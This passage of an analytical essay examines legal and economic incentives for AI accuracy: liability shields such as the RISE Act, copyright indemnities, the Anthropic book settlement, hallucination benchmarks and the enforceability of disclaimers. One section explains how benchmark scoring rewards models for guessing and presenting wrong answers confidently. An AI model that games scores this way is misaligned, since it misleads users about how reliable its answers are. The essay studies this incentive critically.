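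*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) argues that lawsuits are a poor way to govern AI legal services and could stifle innovation. Many of these services come from young companies with little money, which have no reason to worry about damages that exceed their assets. A company with $500,000 in assets loses no more from a $50 million judgment than from a $500,000 one. Liability might therefore deter cautious companies from entering the market while having little effect on reckless ones.

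Others would welcome the withdrawal of some AI services. The Guardian's *AI and Liability* (2026) accepts that companies may be unable to run AI lawyers, doctors and media influencers profitably if they are liable for what those systems say and do. The essay compares these systems to untrustworthy human services and says the law has no duty to accommodate either.

Whether a withdrawal is good depends on what users lose. Society was better off without the second algorithm in Sarel's example, which caused more harm than it earned. The answer about the dose was worth ten times the harm it risked. Full liability would make the developer abandon both. The risk of losing valuable services is a good argument against full liability, but a smaller share of liability would reduce that risk. If the developer bore 4% of the harm from the dose answer, it would owe 8 cents on average and still earn 2 cents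 by answering.

### The case for protecting developers by law

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, has proposed protection for developers that relies on professionals to check AI output. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), her office says that physicians, lawyers, engineers and financial advisors who use AI keep their legal duty to verify its output and stand behind their advice. Lummis says her bill "creates predictable standards that encourage safer AI development while preserving professional autonomy."

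The *RISE Act of 2025*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress that June, would protect AI developers from civil liability for errors, including false or fabricated output, that their products make when licensed professionals use them to serve clients. Its stated reasoning is that uncertainty about liability hinders the responsible use of AI in professional services, and that professionals are already obliged to understand their tools.

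To qualify for this protection, developers would have to publish a model card before releasing a product, describing its training data, test results and limitations. Before release, they would also have to publish its specification, meaning the instructions that shape its behavior, and explain any parts they withheld as trade secrets. They would have to give professionals clear documentation of how the product is known to fail. A developer that discovered a serious new kind of failure would have 30 days to update these documents, or it could lose its protection for harm that the delay caused. The protection would not cover reckless or willful misconduct.

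These conditions make Lummis's proposal stronger than an ordinary disclaimer because developers would have to disclose some information about quality in return for immunity. Market pressure depends on buyers having that information. The bill's effect on accuracy would depend on whether a surgeon or a lawyer could use the documents to predict a model's errors in their own work, since a developer could honestly report a high error rate and still keep its immunity.

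The bill also goes further than a contract can, because it would block state-law claims over the error even from people who had never agreed to anything, provided the developer met the bill's conditions. A lawyer's client could still sue the lawyer, so the lawyer would have good reason to check citations. But if the lawyer could not pay, the client would bear the loss, and the developer would lose money from the error only if its customers noticed it.

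## The view that copyright indemnities make developers more careful

Developers rarely agree to pay for false answers, but many promise to pay if their models copy protected work. That promise could reduce infringement in two ways. It may signal that a developer's models seldom infringe, because the promise then costs little to make. It may also act as a commitment, because a developer that has to pay for infringement saves money by preventing it.

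### The promise as a signal

Buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones will pay the same price for both, so sellers of bad products have a reason to hide their quality. Economists call this the lemons problem. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) examines how a warranty can help. Few buyers can judge how well a factory built a car, but anyone can tell when it breaks down. Similarly, a business cannot inspect a developer's training data, but it will know if a publisher sues it.

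Suppose a seller charges *p* and pays *w* when the product fails, which happens with probability *f*. Its average revenue per sale is

*p* − *f* × *w*

If each customer faces a chance *f* of a claim, each extra dollar in the price pays for 1/*f* dollars of cover. The developer can add $100 of cover per extra dollar if the chance is 1%, but only $20 if it is 5%. Generous cover at a low price would then suggest that the model is unlikely to draw copyright claims.

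According to Grossman, in Michael Spence's 1977 model, high-quality sellers offer larger warranties, and buyers who know how warranties relate to quality can tell the sellers apart.

In Grossman's own result, by contrast, the seller offers full cover whatever the quality of its product. He considers a single seller whose customers dislike risk and will never deal with it again. They know that full cover is best for the two sides together, so if the seller offers less, they conclude that it expects to gain at their expense and refuse to buy. Buyers learn nothing about the product from an offer of full cover, but they don't need to, because they no longer bear the loss.

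The copyright indemnities look more like Grossman's result than Spence's. Six developers announced theirs between September and December 2023. If only developers with unusually clean models could afford the promise, rivals would probably not have matched it so quickly. The amount of cover is also a poor guide to how clean the training data is. Adobe trained Firefly on pictures it had the right to use, yet its Creative Cloud terms cap its liability at $10,000 per output or claim, while Anthropic's indemnity has no cap. The comparison is imperfect, since Adobe also covers trademark and privacy claims.

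A missing accuracy warranty is weak evidence that a model is unreliable. Grossman's reasoning implies that buyers who see full cover for copyright and none for false output should assume the worst about false output. But he assumes that buyers cannot affect whether the product fails, and AI users can check the output. Lutz (1989), in *Warranties as Signals under Consumer Moral Hazard*, finds that when buyers choose how carefully to maintain a product, a seller may signal high quality with a low warranty and a low price.

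### The promise as a commitment

Grossman treats quality as fixed before the seller writes the warranty, so an indemnity that works as a signal only shows how much copyright risk a model already carries. An indemnity that commits the developer to paying for copied output gives it a reason to reduce that risk by licensing more of its training data, filtering the output, or removing duplicates from the data. Removing duplicates helps because models are more likely to repeat passages that appear many times in the data.

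Suppose a developer has 10,000 business customers, and each has a 1% chance a year of facing a copyright claim that costs $50,000. The expected loss is $500 per customer, or $5 million in total. A better filter would cost the developer $2 million and reduce the chance of a claim to 0.2%, which would cut the expected loss by $4 million. If customers bear the claims and cannot see how well the filter works, they won't pay more for it, so the developer doesn't build it.

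With an indemnity, the developer itself saves the $4 million, so it builds the filter. It can also charge each customer up to $500 more, because the indemnity removes a $500 expected loss. At the full $500, the developer brings in an extra $5 million and spends $2 million on the filter and $1 million on the remaining claims, so it gains $2 million by offering the indemnity.

De Chiara and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's copyright indemnity could encourage customers to adopt its software and commit Microsoft to investing more in avoiding infringement. They do not test this against what Microsoft spent. Their model of false output also fits a user who writes text, music or code and discards anything that turns out to contain protected material. The model implies that liable developers will still invest somewhat too little, because they ignore losses that remain with the user, such as damage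 to the user's reputation.

Microsoft's own account is closer to the signal theory. Smith and Nowbar pointed to the filters the company had already built and presented the promise as an extension of roughly two decades of defending customers against patent claims. The incentives they mentioned came from the conditions on customers. They wrote that requiring customers to use the filters meant "creating incentives for everyone to better respect copyright concerns."

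The strength of a commitment depends on how many customers use it. Golding (1982), in *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, models a market in which half the buyers never claim on their warranties. A company improves its product until

*marginal cost of quality = share of buyers who claim × warranty payment*

A $50,000 payment that only half the eligible customers claim therefore gives the company the same incentive as a $25,000 payment that all of them claim. Customers who never claim still benefit, because other people's claims keep quality up.

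A business that loses its indemnity by switching off a filter has the same effect on an AI developer as one that never claims. In a second version of the model, companies also choose how long customers must wait to get paid, and Golding finds that they have no incentive to minimize the wait. A developer can likewise reduce its indemnity costs by making its output less likely to infringe or by setting stricter conditions, which do not reduce infringement.

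### Lawsuits against the developers themselves

An indemnity may give developers little extra reason to be careful if copyright owners already sue them directly. On July 20, 2026, a federal judge gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with a group of authors and publishers. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the company will pay about $3,000 per book for more than 482,000 books. The total would cover 7,500 indemnity claims of $200,000 each, and Anthropic would owe it even if it had never offered its customers an indemnity.

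Anthropic could have lost far more at trial than the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay. Potential damages ran into the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* says that a defeat could have bankrupted the company. A developer facing that risk already has a strong reason to take copyright seriously, with or without an indemnity.

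But the case was about how Anthropic obtained its books, not what its models wrote. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on the authors' books was fair use, a defense under US copyright law. He also found that Anthropic had violated their rights by keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a central library. The ruling gives developers good reason to buy books instead of downloading pirated copies, but a model can reproduce a page from a purchased book just as easily.

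The settlement preserves this distinction. Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the authors gave up claims over the acquisition, storage and use of the listed books for training and related research up to August 25, 2025. According to Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a summary by a firm representing the authors, they kept all claims over output, past and future. Anthropic received no license for future training, agreed to destroy the pirated files, and certified that it had not used material from the two pirate libraries in any commercial model.

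Other direct claims against developers continue. When the judge approved the settlement, Reuters described the lawsuit as one of dozens brought by copyright owners against technology companies over AI training, and the first major US case to settle. Some authors and publishers had opted out and were still suing Anthropic separately.

An indemnity for output therefore covers a risk that the settlement left open. It adds to a developer's incentives only where copyright owners would otherwise have collected from customers. Suppose copied output leads to $10 million of successful claims a year, of which $6 million fall on the developer and $4 million on its customers. A filter that prevented half of each would save the developer $3 million a year without an indemnity and $5 million with one. The indemnity would therefore change the developer's decision only if the filter cost between $3 million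 and $5 million a year.

The range shrinks if copyright owners rarely sue customers, as The Stack expected in early 2024. If customers faced only $0.5 million of the claims, the indemnity would matter only for a filter costing between $4.75 million and $5 million.

### Promises that win customers

A company may also offer an indemnity simply because it helps sell software. Wilson Sonsini interpreted the announcements as an attempt to address business customers' concerns. Microsoft announced its indemnity before some of the products it covered were generally available. Directions on Microsoft (2023), an analyst firm, noted that month that about 20 customers were testing the company's Copilot for security work, and that its Copilots for SharePoint and OneDrive did not seem to exist yet. Microsoft had said that Microsoft 365 Copilot would cost $360 per user per year once it was generally available.

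At that price, an indemnity that reassures customers can bring in more than it costs, even if Microsoft doesn't improve its filters. Suppose 100 companies with 1,000 employees each are considering the product. Eighty would buy it without an indemnity, and all 100 would buy it with one. The additional 20 companies would bring in $7.2 million a year. If the indemnity costs Microsoft an average of $20,000 per company, it would spend $2 million and come out $5.2 million ahead, before other costs.

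Large companies can also pay claims that would ruin a small one. Suppose a large developer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $5 million claim each year. It expects about one claim a year, at a cost of $500 per customer. A small rival has 100 customers and a model that infringes only a fifth as often, so it expects one claim in 500 years. But if the rival has $1 million in assets, it could pay at most a fifth of that claim. A cautious buyer may therefore prefer the large developer's indemnity, even though the small developer's model infringes less often.

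These motives undermine the indemnity as a signal, because buyers cannot tell whether a developer offers it because its model is unlikely to infringe copyright or because it can afford to pay claims. They weaken the commitment theory much less. A developer that made the promise only to increase sales still has to pay the claims, so it saves money by preventing them. Announcing the indemnity early may even strengthen this incentive, because the developer can still change the product.

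### Customers with less reason to check

Customers with an indemnity may take less care, like the surgeon in De Chiara and colleagues' example who stops checking when the developer is liable. Developers limit this problem by attaching conditions to the indemnity, which can even make customers more careful than they would be without one. Suppose a copyright filter costs a newspaper $20,000 a year in blocked drafts and wasted staff time, and reduces its expected copyright claims from $30,000 to $15,000. Without an indemnity, the newspaper would lose money by using the filter, because the filter saves it only $15,000. If an indemnity covered all its claims on condition that it used the filter, the newspaper would spend $20,000 to avoid $30,000 in expected claims.

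| Arrangement | Newspaper's cost with the filter on | Newspaper's cost with the filter off | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No indemnity | $35,000 | $30,000 | Off |
| Indemnity without conditions | $20,000 | $0 | Off |
| Indemnity only if the filter is on | $20,000 | $30,000 | On |

In this example the filter costs more than it saves, so keeping it on is wasteful unless the copying it blocks would also harm authors who would never have sued. The indemnity's conditions make customers follow the developer's rules, which may not be good.

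Conditions can also cause the needless checking that De Chiara and colleagues predict, when users check only to qualify for compensation. For low-risk tasks, this pays when

*H* > *k* / [(1 − *m*) × *b*]

where *H* is the harm, *k* the cost of a check, *m* the chance that the check catches a faulty output, and *b* the chance that the decision turns out to be harmful. With a $2 check that catches 80% of faults and a 1% chance of harm, users will check whenever the harm would exceed $1,000. If the check catches only 50%, the threshold falls to $400. A worse check is more attractive because it leaves more of the liability with the developer.

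Microsoft's conditions avoid some of this waste, because customers set up the filters once and don't have to check every document to stay covered. The required testing is more prone to waste, because a customer gains from having a test report on file even if the test was too weak to find much.

### When filters and accuracy compete for a budget

Even if an indemnity reduces infringement, it may draw effort away from accuracy. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain how rewarding one task can harm another, using the example of paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics of such pay expected teachers to concentrate on the basic skills that tests measure and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

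An indemnity makes the developer pay for infringement claims, so it has a reason to prevent infringement, much as a teacher paid by test scores has a reason to teach basic skills. If the contract disclaims responsibility for accuracy and customers cannot observe accuracy, the developer is not rewarded for improving it.

In the simplest version of the model, with no concern about risk, the best reward for another unit of the measured task is

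*B*₁ − *k* × *B*₂

Here *B*₁ is the value of that unit, *B*₂ is the value of a unit of the unmeasured task, and *k* is how much of the unmeasured task each extra unit of the measured one displaces. Suppose an hour of work on filters is worth $100 and an hour on accuracy is worth $150. If each extra hour on filters takes half an hour from accuracy, the best reward falls from $100 to $25. If it takes 48 minutes, the best reward is −$20, so it would be better to discourage work on filters. If work on filters instead makes accuracy easier to work on, *k* is negative and the best reward exceeds $100.

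Holmstrom and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain why home remodeling contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time. Owners can measure delay easily, but they also want courtesy and attention to detail, which a contractor in a hurry might neglect. When the unmeasured part of the job is essential, the best contract in their model is a fixed fee, provided the contractor will do some good work without a bonus. Similarly, an AI developer needs some reason besides damages to care about accuracy, such as pride or the fear of losing customers.

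How much an indemnity harms accuracy depends on whether the developer's budget can grow. Suppose a developer has $1 million to divide between filters and accuracy. Spending $*x* million on filters prevents $6√*x* million in infringement losses, and spending $*y* million on accuracy prevents $8√*y* million in losses from false output. Customers notice only some of the improvement in accuracy, so the developer earns 20% of what the improvement saves them. The developer bears 20% of infringement losses through direct lawsuits, and an indemnity raises this share to 80%.

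| | Spent on filters | Spent on accuracy | Infringement losses prevented | False-output losses prevented | Total prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No indemnity | $0.36m | $0.64m | $3.6m | $6.4m | $10.0m |
| Indemnity, fixed budget | $0.90m | $0.10m | $5.7m | $2.5m | $8.2m |
| Indemnity, budget can grow | $5.76m | $0.64m | $14.4m | $6.4m | $20.8m |

If the developer's budget is fixed, the indemnity reduces spending on accuracy by more than four-fifths, and the extra infringement it prevents does not make up for the additional false output. If the developer can increase its budget, it spends more on filters and the same amount on accuracy. Large developers can usually find more money for a project that pays for itself, so a fixed budget probably better describes the months before a release, when experienced engineers and testing time are scarce.

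A developer can also protect accuracy by how it divides work among its staff. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure ones to another. A separate copyright team could then respond to the cost of claims without taking engineers away from work on reducing false output.

The example assumes that filters don't affect accuracy, but they may. If a filter stops a model from quoting an interview word for word, the model may paraphrase it and get the meaning wrong. Removing copyrighted books from the training data also removes the facts in them, whereas licensing a medical reference work could add reliable facts. Removing duplicates makes copying less likely, but it may also leave the model with fewer repetitions of a rare fact. The size of these effects is uncertain. An indemnity that leads a developer to license reference works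 might improve accuracy as a side effect, but one that leads it only to block matching text probably would not.

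## Whether buyers can tell how often a model is wrong

Defenders and critics of disclaimers agree that a developer can charge for accuracy only if buyers can see it, but they disagree about how much of it buyers see.

If buyers notice only part of an improvement in reliability, the developer may still have too little incentive to make it. In the introductory example, the developer needed $7.5 million in extra revenue from an improvement that saved customers $9.5 million. Customers would therefore have to recognize, and pay for, about 79% of their savings. If they recognized only half, the developer could collect at most $4.75 million and would leave the errors in place.

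### Few shoppers open the contract

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of those read only a small part. Shoppers can easily pull up competing licenses online, so Bakos and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is the effort of reading and understanding them. Displaying the terms more prominently has little effect. Marotta-Wurgler, in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, also found that people who did read a license were just as likely to buy when it was one-sided.

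The 2014 study tested the informed-minority hypothesis, the idea behind Priest's argument that companies compete for the few customers who read the terms. Suppose a company earns $10 from each customer and could save $1 per customer by adding a harsh clause. If 10% of customers read the clause and leave, the company loses $1 per original customer and saves only 90 cents, so it has no reason to add it. If 0.2% leave, it loses 2 cents and saves almost $1.

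OpenAI's terms state that output may be wrong, but not how often. Users who have never opened the terms may still know from a year's work that a model invents citations. The 0.2% figure is therefore a problem for theories in which buyers compare contracts, such as Grossman's. It also suggests that a developer would win few consumers with an accuracy warranty unless it advertised it. But the figure is little evidence about whether consumers would notice a more accurate model.

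### How AA-Omniscience scores an answer

Public tests let buyers learn how accurate a model is before its errors harm them. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The model cannot use web search or other tools, and it is instructed to answer only if it is confident.

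One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partly correct, 28 is wrong, and "I'm not certain" counts as an abstention. Another AI model grades the answers.

If *c* is the number of correct answers, *p* partly correct answers, *i* incorrect answers and *a* abstentions, the three main results are:

*accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)*

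*net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)*

*hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)*

The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a correct one, and subtracts nothing for an abstention. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, so it is not the share of answers that are wrong.

The hallucination rate can rank models in the opposite order to the one a buyer would expect. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right and 8 wrong, and abstains from 2. Its hallucination rate is 80%, because it answered 8 of the 10 questions it didn't get right. Another model gets 20 right and 20 wrong, and abstains from 60. Its rate is only 25% (20 of 80), although it gives more than twice as many wrong answers.

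A low rate doesn't show that a model is useful either. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, in early September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page. A model that abstained from every question would have a rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models in the original study.

### The spread in late 2026

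The leading models differ a great deal. The table combines results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 28, 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 17, 2026). Both used version 1.1 of the test. The words in brackets in the table are effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers.

| Model | Published | Hallucination rate | Correct, out of all questions | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of answers given |
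|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | November 17 | 59% | At least 65% | At most 20% | At most 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | October 28 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | October 28 | 11% | 58% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | October 28 | 4% | 48% | 2% | 4% |

The hallucination rates and the two Gemini accuracy figures come from Artificial Analysis. The other figures are approximations calculated from the formulas, and the last column excludes partly correct answers. Opus 5.5's accuracy is calculated from its net score of 48. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second for accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, so it presumably got at least as many questions right as Opus 5.5.

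GPT-6.2 Astra was wrong on at most about a fifth of a set of questions that only an expert should be able to answer, but a buyer who saw only the first figure might think it is wrong more than half the time. The gap between the models is still large, with Opus 5.5 giving nearly four times as many wrong answers as Carbon.

For every 100 questions, Opus 5.5 gave about 7 more correct answers than Carbon and about 13 more wrong ones. Based on this test, a buyer should prefer Opus 5.5 only if the benefit of a correct answer is more than about 1.7 times the harm of a wrong one. That might be true for someone brainstorming quiz questions, but probably not for a pharmacist.

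The results reach the public, but some detail gets lost. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) described Carbon in its headline as the least likely to hallucinate, although Artificial Analysis had found Argon less likely to do so.

Developers' own figures can add to the confusion. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI revised the hallucination rate in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra from an initial 4.2%. An OpenAI spokesperson said that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", which is a wide margin for a rate that low. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the same model's hallucination rate at 51%. Both companies could be right, because their tests may use different questions and divide by different totals, but few buyers would know which figure to use.

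### Why a test can reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep guessing partly because most tests reward it. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One model abstains on those 40, while the other guesses and gets, on average, 70 right and 30 wrong.

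| Scoring rule | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point if correct, 0 otherwise | 60 | 70 |
| Wrong answers also lose 1 point | 60 | 40 |
| Wrong answers also lose 3 points | 60 | −20 |

Under the first rule, the model that gives 30 false answers scores higher than the one that gives none. Kalai and colleagues checked ten well-known tests and found that nine also marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit but might still have scored "I don't know" lower than a fair answer containing false statements. A developer that wants to top the rankings therefore has a reason to train its model to guess.

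*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A buyer who tries out a model for an afternoon may well have the same preference.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the test's instructions. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, because a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points, and a guess with probability *q* of being right earns *q* − 3(1 − *q*) on average, so guessing gains points only when *q* is above 75%. They want the main tests to adopt this rule, since a few specialized hallucination tests would have little influence while many others reward guessing.

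Some tests have moved in this direction. AA-Omniscience deducts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a 50% threshold. Artificial Analysis (2026) also includes the test in the October 2026 version of its headline Intelligence Index, where accuracy gets 10% of the weight and avoiding hallucination gets 5%. If the cautious model in the example guessed once, it would gain 0.1 index points for being right and lose 0.125 for being wrong. Guessing would raise its expected score only if it had a better than 56% chance of being right.

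The same index still gives 10% of its weight to HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult academic questions on which a wrong answer scores no worse than declining to answer. Artificial Analysis also runs a much stricter legal test with Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers. Legal work that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page.

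Developers can also directly reward models in training for saying "I don't know." *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) found that moderate rewards for this could significantly reduce incorrect answers without severely degrading performance, particularly in larger models.

OpenAI cut the hallucination rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra. On the revised test, the rate then rose from 50% in GPT-6 Astra to 59% in its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The successor still gained five points on the headline index, so a buyer who looked only at that index would have missed the higher hallucination rate.

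### From a test score to a buyer's own errors

A model's rank on a test does not show how often it will be wrong in a buyer's own work. Ordinary questions are usually easier than those in AA-Omniscience, and a model in daily use can often search the web, so it may make fewer errors than it does on the test. But few users tell it to answer only when it is confident, which may lead to more.

Suppose an accounting firm asks 1,000 questions a month, and both Opus 5.5 and Carbon answer all the routine ones correctly. On the hard questions, each model is wrong as often as it was on AA-Omniscience. Each wrong answer costs the firm $500.

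| Share of hard questions | Wrong answers from Opus 5.5 | Wrong answers from Carbon | Monthly losses avoided with Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 2 | $3,200 |
| 50% | 87 | 23 | $32,000 |

Carbon makes fewer mistakes in both cases, but the amount the firm should pay to avoid them differs tenfold. The firm can't look up its own share of hard questions. If buyers know which model is better but not by how much, the price can reward accuracy only roughly.

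Even the ranking of models by reliability may change from one set of questions to another. In the original AA-Omniscience study, the top models in the six fields came from three different developers, and Jackson and colleagues warn against assuming that a model's relative reliability extends to other sets of questions. Error rates also depend on how rarely a fact appears in the training data. According to Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A firm that asks about obscure suppliers should therefore expect more errors than one that asks about famous companies.

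Buyers have less reason to worry that developers have trained their models on the test questions. When Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on the public and private questions in the AA-Omniscience benchmark, the average scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points.

### What large customers can find out

A customer can avoid these problems by testing models on its own work, but it has to check many answers. Suppose one model is wrong 1% of the time and another 0.5%. A small business that checks 100 answers from each has a 37% chance of finding no errors from the worse model and a 61% chance of finding none from the better one. It could easily conclude that the two are equally good, or pick the worse one. A bank that checks 10,000 answers from each would find about 100 errors from one and 50 from the other, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

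At $10 a check, the bank's test costs $200,000. That may be sensible for a customer spending millions on AI, but not for someone with a $20 subscription. The results can also become outdated, since developers often reserve the right to change the service.

Small customers may still benefit from the bank's work, because a better model, unlike a better warranty, can reach everyone who uses it. The informed-minority hypothesis is more plausible for model reliability than for contract terms, because the developer's incentive depends on how much informed customers spend. If 50 companies that test a developer's models provide 30% of its profit, the developer has good reason to keep them satisfied, even if it has millions of other customers.

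The bank's testing only partly protects other customers. The bank tests the model on questions that bankers ask, so its complaints may improve summaries of loan documents but not answers about a child's fever. The developer may also serve the bank with its best model at a high effort setting and give free users something cheaper to run. If the bank catches the remaining errors with its own software, that does not help other customers.

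Companies may also keep their results to themselves, especially if knowing which model works best gives them an advantage over competitors. Some share results from their tests. Harvey's legal test has 120 private tasks across 24 areas of practice. Artificial Analysis runs a test from Zapier, whose software connects business applications, with 657 private tasks in areas such as finance and customer support. A two-person law firm can look up how models did on the legal test without paying for its own. Keeping the tasks private makes it harder for developers to train for them, but it also prevents the firm from checking whether the tasks resemble its own cases.

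### Prices and customer reactions

Developers charge by the token, a unit of text that is often shorter than a word. If buyers rewarded a low hallucination rate by itself, models with low rates should cost more per token, other things being equal. The late-2026 prices show no such pattern.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
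| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | $2 | $10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | $4 | $20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | $4 | $20 |

OpenAI charges four times as much for Astra as for Sol, although Astra's hallucination rate is slightly higher. Google's standard price is the same for Carbon and Argon. Token prices can mislead because some models use many more tokens than others, but the cost per task is no better a guide to the hallucination rate. In late October, Artificial Analysis calculated an average cost per task of $7.76 for Carbon, $10.04 for Opus 5.5 and $6.25 for GPT-6 Astra. Carbon's cost fell between those of Opus 5.5 and Astra, which had the same hallucination rate.

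OpenAI's earlier launch fits the theory better. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was little more than half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra cost about 60% more per task at the highest effort setting. But Astra was also more capable in other ways, so customers may have been paying for those other capabilities.

List prices also don't show what people bought. On October 28 Google was offering Carbon and Argon only to selected users, at a temporary 50% discount, so most buyers could not yet have switched to them. Better evidence would come from tracking customers' purchases after a model's published accuracy changed while its price and other abilities stayed the same.

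Customers react to faults they notice. GPT-6.2 Astra reached second place on the Intelligence Index in November, but Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that most user feedback was negative, largely because the model often misjudged what people wanted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said at the launch that the company would make upcoming models nicer to work with. Users can see at once that a model has misunderstood a request, but they may not notice a wrong date in a long report for months, and by then they may not remember that a model supplied it.

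## Whether disclaimers hold up in law

If a court refuses to enforce a disclaimer, the developer owes whatever the law requires, so preventing errors still saves it money. But even an unenforceable disclaimer can reduce what the developer pays if people read it and conclude that they have no claim.

In the introduction's worked example, the developer would spend $8 million to prevent $10 million of harm only if it expected to pay for more than 80% of that harm. Suppose the disclaimer is void, every victim has the same loss, and all of them would win in court. If more than a fifth of them believe the disclaimer and never claim, the developer pays less than $8 million and does not invest, just as if the disclaimer were valid.

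Hardly anyone reads the terms before signing up, but a company may quote them to a customer who complains about a false answer. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) describes how OpenAI's policies might discourage claims over legal advice. Since October 2025, OpenAI has barred users from seeking tailored legal or medical advice from ChatGPT unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, said this makes malpractice claims harder because a client normally has to show some agreement to provide legal advice. Oliver Roberts, another lawyer, said OpenAI might be able to countersue a user for breaking the terms, though he doubted that the terms would be a sufficient defense. The prospect of a countersuit could deter a user with a good claim, but it is unknown how many claims such clauses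 prevent.

A developer also risks little by including a clause that may be unenforceable. Most AI terms apply their disclaimers only as far as the law allows, so if a clause goes too far, the developer will probably lose only the excess. Voiding such clauses does not make them less likely to deter users from suing, but fining developers for using them would.

Whether a clause is valid depends on who is claiming and what harm they suffered. The law applies different rules to business customers, consumers who lose money, consumers who are physically injured, and third parties.

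### Customers who lose money

In the United States, the main rule on limiting remedies for the sale of goods is section 2-719 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted. A seller may replace the usual remedies with a narrower one, such as a refund, unless that remedy fails to serve its purpose. The seller may also exclude consequential losses unless the exclusion is unconscionable, meaning so unfair that a court will not enforce it. Excluding compensation for personal injuries caused by consumer goods is "prima facie unconscionable", so a court will presume it is unfair. Choi and Spier point out that this presumption does not apply to commercial losses.

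These rules favor the developer when its customer is a business. The property company that paid a $20,000 fine after a false answer about permits would probably be bound by the exclusion and the cap in its contract. The homeowner with the same fine is not much better off, because the presumption covers injuries, not fines. The homeowner would have to show that the clause was unconscionable in the circumstances or rely on a state's consumer-protection law.

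A customer's expertise and bargaining power can affect whether a disclaimer holds up. In the case of Joseph Mullan, the pilot with the home-built plane, a trial court threw out the waiver and a jury awarded $155,000. The appeals court disagreed about the waiver, noting that Mullan knew about aircraft, had investigated this one thoroughly and had changed the contract himself. A bank that negotiates with a developer for three months is in a similar position, unlike a ChatGPT subscriber, who cannot change the terms.

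Section 2-719 of the Uniform Commercial Code may not apply to AI, because it governs goods and customers usually reach a model through an online service. If it doesn't apply, general contract law still allows a court to refuse to enforce an unconscionable term.

English law distinguishes more sharply between businesses and consumers. According to the law firm EM Law (2026), a disclaimer in a business contract may have to pass a reasonableness test under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. A precise disclaimer is more likely to pass than a general one. Under a rule called contractual estoppel, a customer that has acknowledged that some output will be inaccurate may also be unable to sue over inaccurate output. These rules give developers some reason to describe their models' weaknesses in detail, which could help buyers too.

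Consumers in the UK have a right to digital content that is of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described. A contract cannot remove these rights, but the standard varies with the product. A small glitch in a video game does not breach them, and a court might similarly decide that a reasonable person expects an occasional false answer from a chatbot.

### Physical injuries and the meaning of "product"

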